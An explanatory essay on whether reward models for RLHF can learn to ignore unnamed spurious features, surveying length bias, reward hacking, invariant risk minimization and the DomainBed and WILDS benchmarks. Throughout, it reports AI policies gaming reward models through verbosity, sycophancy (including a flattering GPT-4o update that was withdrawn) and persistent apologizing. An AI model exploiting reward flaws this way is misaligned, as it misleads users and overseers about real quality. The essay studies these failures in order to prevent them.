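# Can reward models learn to ignore misleading features that nobody has named in advance?

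## Reward models, shortcuts and what invariance would require

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good the response is. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another AI system has marked one as better. They then use its scores to train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For mathematics and programming, developers now mostly use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes unit tests. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that reward models trained on preferences remain valuable for open-ended work such as counseling or fiction, where no program can check quality and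 nobody can fully describe it.

A reward model can predict people's choices fairly well and still rely on the wrong cue, and the standard example is length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets. The preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, a collection of human judgments on long answers to questions, 59.6% for technical questions from Stack Exchange, and 63.1% for a set of synthetic dialogues. These preferences are mild and have a reasonable explanation, since longer answers often contain more information. Yet the reward models trained on these pairs gave scores whose correlation with length was between 0.55 and 0.72 across responses to the same prompt. When the researchers trained a policy against the WebGPT reward model, its average answer grew from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230. Only 2% of the gain in reward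 remained when they compared answers of similar length.

Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models could barely separate most pairs. Length pointed to an answer in most of the pairs they separated with confidence, and most of their confident mistakes also followed length. The models seem to have learned much of their preference for length from a small set of easy examples, which would help explain how a 56% leaning became a correlation of 0.72.

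Developers have since tried to correct the length bias, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found that an older one still favored verbose answers, while several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that bias, marked verbose answers down even when they were correct. Length is also the easy case, because everybody knows to look for it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a bias that few developers would have thought to test for, in which a reward model had come to give high scores to apologies. The policy then apologized persistently, and training collapsed.

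### Training on pairs

Write r(x, y) for the score that a reward model gives to response y on prompt x. The usual training method assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Only the difference matters. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, adding the same amount to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Training then adjusts the network to minimize the average of

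−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over all the pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. This is a case of empirical risk minimization (ERM), the plain method of pooling the training data and minimizing average error on it.

This loss does not depend on why an answer was preferred. Suppose a reward model could detect only which of two answers is longer. On the Stack Exchange data, where the longer answer wins 59.6% of the time, the model would minimize the loss by giving the longer answer a bonus of log(0.596/0.404), or about 0.39 points. This would lower the average loss from 0.693, the value for coin-flipping, to 0.675. Because ERM minimizes the average loss, even this small improvement is enough for the model to reward length. A real reward model also measures quality, but imperfectly, so it will give length some weight wherever length improves its predictions of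 the label.

### How optimization enlarges a small error

The cheapest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling: draw N responses from the language model and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their output distributions are. The constant β sets the price of moving away. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give in *Reward Bias Substitution*:

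π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The exponential amplifies the length bias. With β at 0.1, the length bonus of 0.39 points multiplies the odds of a longer response over an otherwise equal shorter one by about 50.

Optimization can amplify rare errors even more. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error. A test on held-out pairs averages the error over ordinary responses, but optimization picks the responses with the highest total, so it favors those with large positive errors. Suppose that one response in ten thousand contains an odd phrase that adds one undeserved point to its score, and that all responses are otherwise equal. A test set of a few thousand pairs may well not contain the phrase. Best-of-16 sampling would select a response containing it on about one prompt in 600, but best-of-10,000 would do so on 63% of prompts. Under the formula above, again with β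 at 0.1, the phrase would appear in more than two-thirds of the policy's responses.

Lamparth and colleagues use "audit distribution" for the fixed prompts and responses on which developers test a reward model, and "policy-induced distribution" for the responses that the optimized policy produces. A reward model that is accurate on the audit distribution may still score policy-induced responses inaccurately, because the policy may produce responses that were rare or absent in the preference data.

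Reward hacking occurs when a reward model's score rises without a matching rise in real quality. When quality first rises and then falls, this is also called overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure it carefully. Because human labels would have cost too much, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model, then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, the gold score fitted d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. True quality therefore peaks at d = a/(2b), but this peak cannot be detected from the smaller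 reward model's score.

They attribute the fall to length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may extend that rule to lengths at which it no longer holds. It can also go wrong at ordinary lengths, because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length does not make an answer informative.

Developers can limit optimization with a KL penalty. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like early stopping, halting the policy sooner on the same curve without raising the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward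 models they measured looked light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring.

More data of the same kind helps slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a law in which the achievable gain in quality grows as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Doubling how far a policy can usefully move, measured in KL divergence, therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. The law comes from an idealized model, but it fitted their experiments closely. Caution and extra data limit how far a policy can exploit a shortcut, but the shortcut stays in the reward model, which is why a reward model that never relied on it is desirable.

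### Invariant, spurious and unnamed features

The idea of training for invariance comes from work on image classifiers. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that has to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures are on green pasture and most of the camels are in desert, so the network can do well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on pasture in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass then differs between the countries, but cows have the same shape in both.

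Each country here is an environment, meaning a part of the data collected under one condition. An environment label records which part an example belongs to. An invariant feature is one whose relation to the correct label stays the same in every environment considered. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data without determining it, so the relation may not hold elsewhere. ERM pools the data from the two countries, which discards the information about how these relations differ between them. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the common practice of shuffling data before training destroys the same information.

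They also give a small numerical case in which plain training puts most of the weight on the wrong variable. Let X₁ cause Y, and let Y cause X₂, with random noise of variance σ² in the first step and 1 in the second. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). This weight is 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10 and 0.95 where it is 20, which leaves under a tenth for X₁, the actual cause. More data would not change these weights, since X₂ is the better predictor in both environments. But if something sets X₂ to a million in a new environment, the prediction is worthless, while a rule that uses only X₁ still works.

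Agreement with the user can be a shortcut in preference data, as the pasture was in the earlier example. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of training pairs in which the preferred response mostly agrees with the user. The reward model learns to reward agreement, and misranks test pairs in which the better response disagrees. One could imagine two environments, one in which most users state correct beliefs and one in which many are mistaken. The preferred response would agree with the user far more often in the first, but it would be the more accurate one in both.

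This requirement is demanding because the shortcut's relation to preference has to vary across environments while real quality's relation to preference stays the same. If the longer answer won by the same margin everywhere, length would look invariant in the data. Variation alone is also weak evidence that a feature is a shortcut. The longer answer won 55.7% of pairs in one of Singhal and colleagues' datasets and 63.1% in another, but some kinds of question may need longer answers. Under a stricter test from Lamparth and colleagues, a feature is spurious if expected true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. They concede that length may not count as spurious under this test, because it is partly informative.

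An unnamed feature is a spurious feature that no developer has listed, measured or written a test for. Many published remedies miss such features because they start from a list of known ones. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier methods for this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, and add that it is hard to anticipate every pattern a policy might exploit. Removing a listed feature can even push a policy toward another spurious feature. For example, a length penalty made one policy's answers shorter but overconfident.

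### Three questions that need separate answers

Discussions of robust reward models often run together three questions whose answers could well differ.

There is reason to doubt that preference pairs alone can teach a reward model to ignore an unnamed feature. Suppose that in every pair the preferred response is both more accurate and longer. A reward model that scores accuracy, length or any mixture of the two fits the data perfectly, and more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish between these models. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that many reward functions explain the same preference data, whatever its size, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. There is also a proof that unlabelled data cannot settle the choice between these functions. A particular network might still learn to score accuracy, but the cause would be something other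 than the pairs, perhaps what it learned in pretraining.

Extra information might help a reward model learn to ignore a misleading feature without anyone naming it. This could be environment labels, a statement of the qualities that ought to count, or pairs edited so that only one of those qualities changes. But a fair test has to keep all information about the misleading feature out of the method. If researchers tune a method on data built to expose length bias, the tuning gives the method information about length, so its success there is weak evidence about features that nobody has thought of.

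The remaining question is whether developers can find an unnamed shortcut before release. This does not depend on invariance. A reward model with many shortcuts may do little harm if someone catches each one in time.

Developers start using a reward model when policy training begins, but users don't encounter the policy until release. In between, developers can examine responses that optimization has already pushed toward the reward model's errors, which no fixed test set provides. In one of Baldo and colleagues' counseling runs, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A pattern that is nearly invisible in an audit can be obvious by the end of training, which is still before release. Finding a shortcut that late wastes computation and may require a second training run.

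Someone has to act on what the responses show. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI blamed too much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Researchers had been writing about sycophancy for years, but the testers had no explicit instructions to look for it. Some testers remarked that the model seemed slightly off, but trials with users had gone well, and OpenAI released it.

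## DomainBed and the comparison of plain training with eight alternatives

Environment labels are one kind of extra information that might help a network ignore a misleading feature nobody has named. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from image classifiers. By 2020, researchers had worked for about a decade on domain generalization, which means training a classifier on data from several environments, or domains, so that it also works in a new one. They had published more than thirty algorithms, but had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty).

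*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares plain training on the pooled data, or ERM, with eight other algorithms under the same conditions, using a software testbed called DomainBed. The first version of the paper, from July 2020, covers these nine algorithms, and the version published in 2021 covers fourteen.

### Seven datasets and 45,900 networks

Five of the seven datasets contain pictures from different places or in different styles. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals from cameras at different locations. The other two datasets alter MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle in each domain, and Colored MNIST colors them red or green. For each dataset, the researchers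 hid one domain, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They did this for each domain in turn.

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to contain a shortcut. The task is to say whether a digit is below five. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that recognizes every shape matches the label only 75% of the time. They then chose the colors so that color agreed with the label for 90% of the digits in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. Color predicts the label better than shape does in the first two domains and is badly misleading in the third.

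For each algorithm and each hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in the 2020 version. They compared three methods of model selection, which here means choosing among the 20 settings. Training-domain selection keeps the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation omits each training domain in turn and keeps the setting that does best on the omitted ones. Test-domain selection uses held-out examples from the hidden domain. The researchers did not consider this a valid way to compare algorithms, because a developer would not have such examples, but it indicates whether the 20 settings included a good one.

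### What IRM, group DRO and CORAL change

Write R_d for the average loss on domain d. ERM minimizes the sum of R_d over the training domains.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every domain. Checking this exactly would require training a separate classifier for each domain at every step. In practice, IRM multiplies the network's output f by a number w, fixed at 1, and measures how quickly each domain's loss would change if w moved. It then minimizes

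Σ_d [ R_d(f) + λ · (∂R_d(w·f)/∂w at w = 1)² ],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero if the output is already scaled correctly for that domain.

If a network trains on the two Colored MNIST domains in which color usually agrees with the label, and it uses only color, its best score is the logarithm of the odds that they agree. That is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, in one domain and log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in the other. No single score is right for both, so the penalty cannot be zero. Shape is right 75% of the time in both domains, so a network that uses only shape can give a score of 1.10 in both and have zero penalty. If λ is large enough, the total is lower for shape, even though color predicts the training labels better.

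Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) changes the weights of the domains instead of adding a penalty. At each step it multiplies each domain's weight by exp(η·R_d), where η is a small constant, rescales the weights to sum to one, and takes a training step on the weighted loss. Domains with higher loss gain weight, so training moves toward minimizing the loss on the worst domain. On the same two domains, the weight would shift toward the one where color predicts the label correctly 80% of the time. Color still predicts the label better than shape does there, so a model trained with group DRO would keep using color.

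CORAL, short for correlation alignment, makes the network's internal features look statistically alike in every domain. For each pair of domains i and j it adds a penalty proportional to

‖μ_i − μ_j‖² + ‖C_i − C_j‖²,

where μ is the average of the features and C is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. The labels do not enter this penalty. About half the digits are red in every domain of Colored MNIST, so a feature that records only color has the same average and variance everywhere, and CORAL does not penalize it. The method suits differences in appearance, such as those between photographs and sketches.

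Of the other five algorithms, three also match features across domains, one trains on blends of examples from different domains, and one simulates the shift to a new domain during training.

### Near-equal averages

The table gives accuracy in percent from the 2020 version.

| Algorithm | Seven datasets, training-domain selection | Seven datasets, test-domain selection | Colored MNIST, training-domain selection | Colored MNIST, leave-one-domain-out | Colored MNIST, test-domain selection |
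|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 32.2 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 29.9 | 57.6 |

None of the eight alternatives beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection method. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%.

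The 2021 version gave similar results. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) reprints that version's figures for four of the datasets, on which ERM averages 68.9%, IRM 68.5% and group DRO 67.6%. SagNet, one of the algorithms added in the 2021 version, reaches 70.2%. It trains a network to disregard the style of an image, a feature its designers had named.

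Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected four reasons for ERM's strength. They had used a larger network than most earlier studies, made heavy random changes to the training images (data augmentation), tuned the hyperparameters carefully and, for Rotated MNIST, used all the digits instead of the usual 1,000. In the 2021 version they measured the first two effects. The larger network added about 3.7 points of accuracy, and data augmentation added about 0.5.

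Only data augmentation is closely related to invariance. The researchers describe it as a way to remove features, since a network trained on randomly recolored images learns to rely less on color. But a person has to choose the alterations, so augmentation removes only features somebody has thought of. The researchers did not augment the two MNIST datasets because they already knew which features would generalize, and using that knowledge would have given away the answer.

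### Choosing a model on Colored MNIST

IRM and ERM both scored about 52% on Colored MNIST under training-domain selection. In two of the three cases, the misleading domain is among the training data, so color agrees with the label about half the time overall. ERM then gains little from color and should score near 75%. In the third case, the misleading domain is held out, and a network that relies on color scores about 10%. The average of these scores is 53%, close to what both algorithms achieved, which suggests that IRM failed on the misleading domain as badly as ERM did.

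The method of selection can explain this failure. On held-out examples from the two ordinary domains, a network that uses only color is right 85% of the time, and one that uses only shape 75%. Choosing the more accurate network therefore means rejecting those in which IRM's penalty has worked. Holding out one domain for selection doesn't help, because color is the better guide in both. It also leaves IRM with only one training domain, so it has nothing to compare.

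Under test-domain selection, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%, a gap far larger than the standard errors of 0.2 and 0.3 points. If neither exceeded about 75% in the two easier cases, IRM must have reached roughly 60% or more on the misleading domain, while ERM may have reached only 25%. The penalty can therefore work, since some of IRM's 20 settings produced a network that relied mostly on shape, but identifying those settings required examples in which color is misleading. IRM had this advantage only on Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, it averaged 69.0% under test-domain selection and ERM averaged 70.7%.

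A developer with such examples could also train on them. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), adding a training domain with the color relation reversed brought the algorithms' worst-domain accuracy much closer to their median.

The same difficulty would arise with a reward model. If longer answers usually win in the preference data, they usually win in the held-out pairs too, so choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy on those pairs favors one that rewards length. A test set built to expose length bias would help only with that bias.

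Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, defend leave-one-domain-out selection. They prove an upper bound on a classifier's expected error in a new domain. The bound is the training error plus terms that grow with the model's complexity and shrink as domains and examples are added. They therefore recommend ERM with stronger regularization, which pushes training toward simpler models, and argue that accuracy on familiar domains is too optimistic a guide. Their proof assumes that the training and test domains are drawn at random from the same population. This could be reasonable for a developer who has many domains, including some where the shortcut fails. But if color predicts the label in the same way in a developer's only two domains, the developer cannot learn from them that the relationship will reverse in a third.

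### The methods that beat ERM in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods beat ERM on DomainBed by clear margins, though often for reasons that have little to do with invariance. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) credits SWAD and MIRO with setting the state of the art. SWAD averages the network's weights over part of training, which leads to a flatter minimum, where the loss changes less if the weights shift slightly. MIRO keeps the network's features close to those it had after pretraining. Neither method penalizes differences between the training domains.

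Cho and colleagues changed only the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. ERM's average accuracy on five datasets was 63.3% with Adam, a standard optimizer, and between 64.1% and 65.3% with three optimizers designed to find flat minima. With their own optimizer, GENIE, it reached 66.9%. GENIE evens out how much different weights contribute to generalization, so that a few highly predictive ones do not dominate. They describe the result as learning domain-invariant features, although GENIE does not use domain labels. When they trained on a single domain, GENIE raised average accuracy on four datasets from 51.2% to 58.5%. That gain cannot come from penalizing differences between domains, because there was only one training domain.

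*Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) argues that flat minima are not enough, and that the gradients from different domains should also point in similar directions. It cites DISAM, which combines a search for flat minima with a limit on how much the loss varies between domains. DISAM improves results most where domains differ greatly. But results from matching gradients are mixed. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that Fish, an earlier gradient-matching method, did not significantly outperform ERM on Colored MNIST or PACS.

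The clearest evidence on alignment comes from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026). Its method, MESSI, sends each image through a weighted mixture of small subnetworks, called experts, and aligns features only between domains that use the same expert. Under training-domain selection, MESSI averaged 66.2% on four datasets, against 61.9% for ERM with the same pretrained network.

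On PACS, ERM scored 86.2%. Adding the experts without any alignment raised this to 89.1%, and the full method reached 90.9%, so more than half of the total gain came from the architecture. Aligning every domain with every other lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 87.1%. Nguyen and colleagues explain this drop by proving that each additional domain adds a constraint, which can force the network to discard information about the label. For example, it might discard a feature that is useful in photographs and paintings but absent from sketches. In a separate test on digits that were both rotated and colored, stronger CORAL penalties steadily reduced accuracy.

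Margins can also depend on whether researchers train the whole network. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose SaCRL, which chooses between three definitions of invariance according to the data. When they trained only the layers on top of a frozen backbone, SaCRL beat ERM by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.4 on VLCS and 3.1 on Office-Home. They used the test domain to choose the penalty's strength, so these figures are hard to compare with those from training-domain selection. When they also fine-tuned the backbone, with PACS photographs as the hidden domain, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

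That was one domain, and an easy one for a network pretrained on photographs, so the advantage might survive fine-tuning in others. But developers usually fine-tune a reward model's backbone, so results with a frozen backbone are a poor guide to how reward models would perform. On the misleading domain of Colored MNIST, SaCRL scored 45.2%, ERM 27.2% and IRM 21.3%, all below the 50% expected from random guessing.

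Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, on inputs that combine video, sound, text or sensor readings. They trained 7,402 networks with nine methods, including ERM, on six datasets, and used training-domain selection throughout. They call the improvements over ERM marginal. That is fair for sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but it understates the gain in diagnosing motor faults, where a method called MOOSA reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%.

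MOOSA's extra training consists mainly of puzzles, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. JAT, which trains explicitly for features that do not reveal the domain, beat ERM by only one point on the motor data. No method was consistently best. With video and sound, MBCD beat ERM by five points at recognizing actions in kitchens but by only about one point on the other set of action videos. On the motor data, MBCD came last, slightly below ERM.

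### Whether the datasets contain shortcuts that fail

A tie with ERM would be poor evidence against invariance methods if ignoring shortcuts did not help on these datasets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this is true of many popular benchmarks. "Accuracy on the line" is the pattern in which models that are more accurate on familiar domains are also more accurate on new ones. A harmful shortcut should break this pattern, because models that rely on it more do better on familiar domains and worse on new ones. On Colored MNIST, for example, a network that uses color scores 85% on the two ordinary domains and 10% on the third, while one that uses shape scores 75% on all three. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that benchmarks showing the pattern lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test.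 *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a condition for a reliable test: the relation between the shortcut and the label reverses or becomes much weaker in the new domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noticed part of the problem in 2020, when they wrote that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably carries no information about how images relate to labels. Their averages are therefore weak evidence about whether IRM can remove a harmful shortcut, and Colored MNIST is much better evidence. The objection applies equally to the newer methods, so a gain of four points on PACS and similar datasets is not evidence that a method has removed one.

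Some of these benchmarks may contain harmful shortcuts that their average scores hide. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets for groups of examples on which accuracy on familiar data no longer predicts accuracy on new data. They found coherent groups of this kind even in test sets where accuracy on familiar data did predict accuracy on new data overall. These groups matter for reward models because optimization can push a policy's responses into them.

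### Pretraining data that already covers the test

In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says the field tends to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. One reason to doubt this is that the large dataset may already include the supposedly new domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes the usual evaluation protocol for not addressing pretrained weights, which can contain information about the test domain.

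*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions. CLIP had seemed to generalize well from photographs to sketches, paintings and other renditions. The researchers labeled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and used the classifiers to assemble 57 million images that were almost all photographs. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. A CLIP model trained on the photographs scored 17.8% on renditions, while one trained on 57 million random web images scored 39.6%. The photograph-only model did slightly better on photographs, so it was not a worse model overall. Replacing 13 million of its training photographs with renditions raised its score on renditions to 40.8%.

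This weakens the claim that scale alone solves the problem, but it matters less for the ranking in DomainBed. All nine algorithms started from the same pretrained network on each of the larger datasets. That network was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains few renditions (about 1% by the researchers' estimate, compared with 14% for the web images). The test sets are a more direct concern because, in several domains of DomainNet, the largest of the seven datasets, at least 5% of the images belong to the opposite category, such as photographs among the paintings. This probably inflates every algorithm's score. Contamination is harder to rule out for reward models, because they start from language models whose pretraining text may include much of what a benchmark treats as new.

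## WILDS, and reward models trained across recorded domains

Most of DomainBed's domains are visual styles or artificial changes to digits. In *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues collected ten datasets whose domains come from ordinary records, such as which hospital prepared a tissue slide, which camera photographed an animal or which customer wrote a review. They kept a dataset only if plain training did much worse when the domain changed, so invariance methods had room to improve on every one.

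Two of the datasets resemble preference data because a network has to predict a human judgment from text. In Amazon, it predicts a customer's star rating from their written review. In CivilComments, it predicts whether crowdworkers rated an online comment as toxic.

### Unseen domains and rare groups

Koh and colleagues treat all data as a mixture of domains, each supplying some share of the examples, and the shares differ between training and testing. In domain generalization, none of the test domains appear in the training data. In subpopulation shift, all of them do, but some are rare, and the researchers score the network on the domain where it does worst. CivilComments is a case of subpopulation shift with 16 overlapping groups. Each of eight demographic identities has one group for toxic comments that mention it and another for harmless comments that mention it.

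If a group is rare, the training data already contain some examples on which the shortcut fails, and a training method can give them more weight. If a domain is unseen, there may be no such examples, and the method has to infer what will hold in the new domain from the differences among known ones. Amazon combines the two problems. Its test reviewers are all new, and the score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so the network does better on about nine in ten reviewers. Both problems also arise for reward models once a policy is optimized against them.

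For datasets that test on unseen domains, Koh and colleagues chose hyperparameters on a third set of domains, absent from both the training and test data. This gives invariance methods a better chance than DomainBed's training-domain selection, which favored networks that kept the shortcut.

### Where group labels helped

The table gives test scores for five of the datasets. Macro F1 averages over animal species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

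| Dataset (domains) | Measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (hospitals) | Average accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam (cameras) | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Py150 (code repositories) | Accuracy on class and method names | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Amazon (reviewers) | 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| CivilComments (demographic mentions) | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

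On the nine datasets other than CivilComments, the three methods beat ERM only once, when CORAL scored slightly higher on iWildCam. The ranking on Camelyon17 is uncertain because scores there varied by six to eight points between runs.

Most of the gain on CivilComments did not need group labels. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and ERM was less accurate on them. Sampling toxic and harmless comments equally often, without demographic labels, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%. Group DRO, which also used labels for whether a comment mentioned a Black identity, reached 70.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. CORAL and IRM sampled the same four groups equally and added a penalty. Sampling those groups equally without a penalty scored 66.2%, so the two penalties contributed almost nothing.

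The methods that used labels for Black identities became slightly more accurate on comments mentioning those identities, but less accurate on some other groups, such as harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people. Using all 512 combinations of toxicity and the eight identities did no better. The adjustment that worked has no direct equivalent for reward models, because every preference pair contains one preferred and one rejected response, so there is no rare label to sample more often.

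On Amazon, none of the three methods helped, and neither did sampling the star ratings equally. ERM's accuracy ranged from 12% for one reviewer to 100% for another. If all reviewers had been equally predictable, chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at 65.4%. It was 53.8%, so some reviewers' ratings are harder to predict than others'. Koh and colleagues suggest that some reviewers may write reviews that reveal little about their ratings, in which case no method of training on text could fix the low accuracy for those reviewers.

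### Unlabelled data and newer methods

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets, in many cases from the test domains. They compared ERM with seven methods that use such data. Most did not beat ERM, and the only clear successes were on tissue slides and satellite images. On Amazon, the best method scored 53.9%, against 54.2% for ERM. On CivilComments, the best scored 66.9%, against 66.6% for ERM with toxic and harmless comments balanced.

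They also trained ERM with the true ratings for the extra Amazon reviews, which the test reviewers had written, but the 10th-percentile accuracy rose only to 56.4%. This fits the suggestion that the text of some reviews is a poor guide to the rating, or that reviewers use the stars differently. It also makes it less likely that a removable shortcut explains most of the gap.

On Camelyon17, data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, raised ERM's score from 70.8% to 82.0%. Some of the alterations change the colors to imitate the different stains that hospitals use. SwAV, which first trains the network to group altered copies of an unlabelled image together, reached 91.4%, while CORAL scored 77.9% despite having unlabelled slides from the test hospital. Sagawa and colleagues note that the successful methods relied heavily on such alterations, which are much less developed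 for text.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method called MBDG that learns from the training data how images vary between domains, then trains the classifier to be invariant to those changes, so no person has to choose the alterations. The large gain on Camelyon17 came from learning to vary color and brightness, and the learned changes worked better than standard alterations. This is good evidence that recorded domains can help a network ignore a feature that nobody has listed. But the feature has to vary between the recorded hospitals, and the altered image has to keep its label. The second condition is harder to meet for text, because rewriting a response in another style may make it better or worse.

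Other recent results also change the ranking of methods on tissue slides. With a pretrained network, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports 96.7% for its method, DCCL, against 88.7% for ERM. On iWildCam, DCCL's lead was small, at 32.7 against 31.3. Progress on predicting human judgments is less clear. In Dong and colleagues' sentiment tests on video, sound and text, four of the eight alternatives to ERM scored below it.

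### What could serve as an environment in preference data

A developer could divide preference data by annotator, prompt source, the model that wrote each response, or date. Public datasets vary in how much of this information they include. Chatbot Arena's release of 33,000 conversations includes the names of both models, an anonymous user ID and the time of each vote. Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness contain little beyond the paired conversations, and no annotator IDs. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which consists of questions and answers from Reddit, records the forum each prompt came from. A company that collects its own labels could presumably record all four.

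Annotator IDs carry useful information. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models predicted the labels of frequent annotators well but failed on new annotators, apparently because the models had learned particular people's habits. But annotators may also disagree about quality. If one rewards brevity and another rewards detail, the relation between a response and its label differs between them for legitimate reasons, and a method that keeps only relations that hold across annotators might discard both preferences.

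*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) studies cases where the relation between input and label differs by domain. A model can then do strictly better if it receives the domain as an input at test time. On PACS, adding this input raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3% with one small pretrained network, but the gain shrank for large ones. A reward model that received the annotator's identity might predict each person's choices better. It would also learn more precisely how much each annotator likes flattery, and the developer would still have to decide whose preferences to train the policy on.

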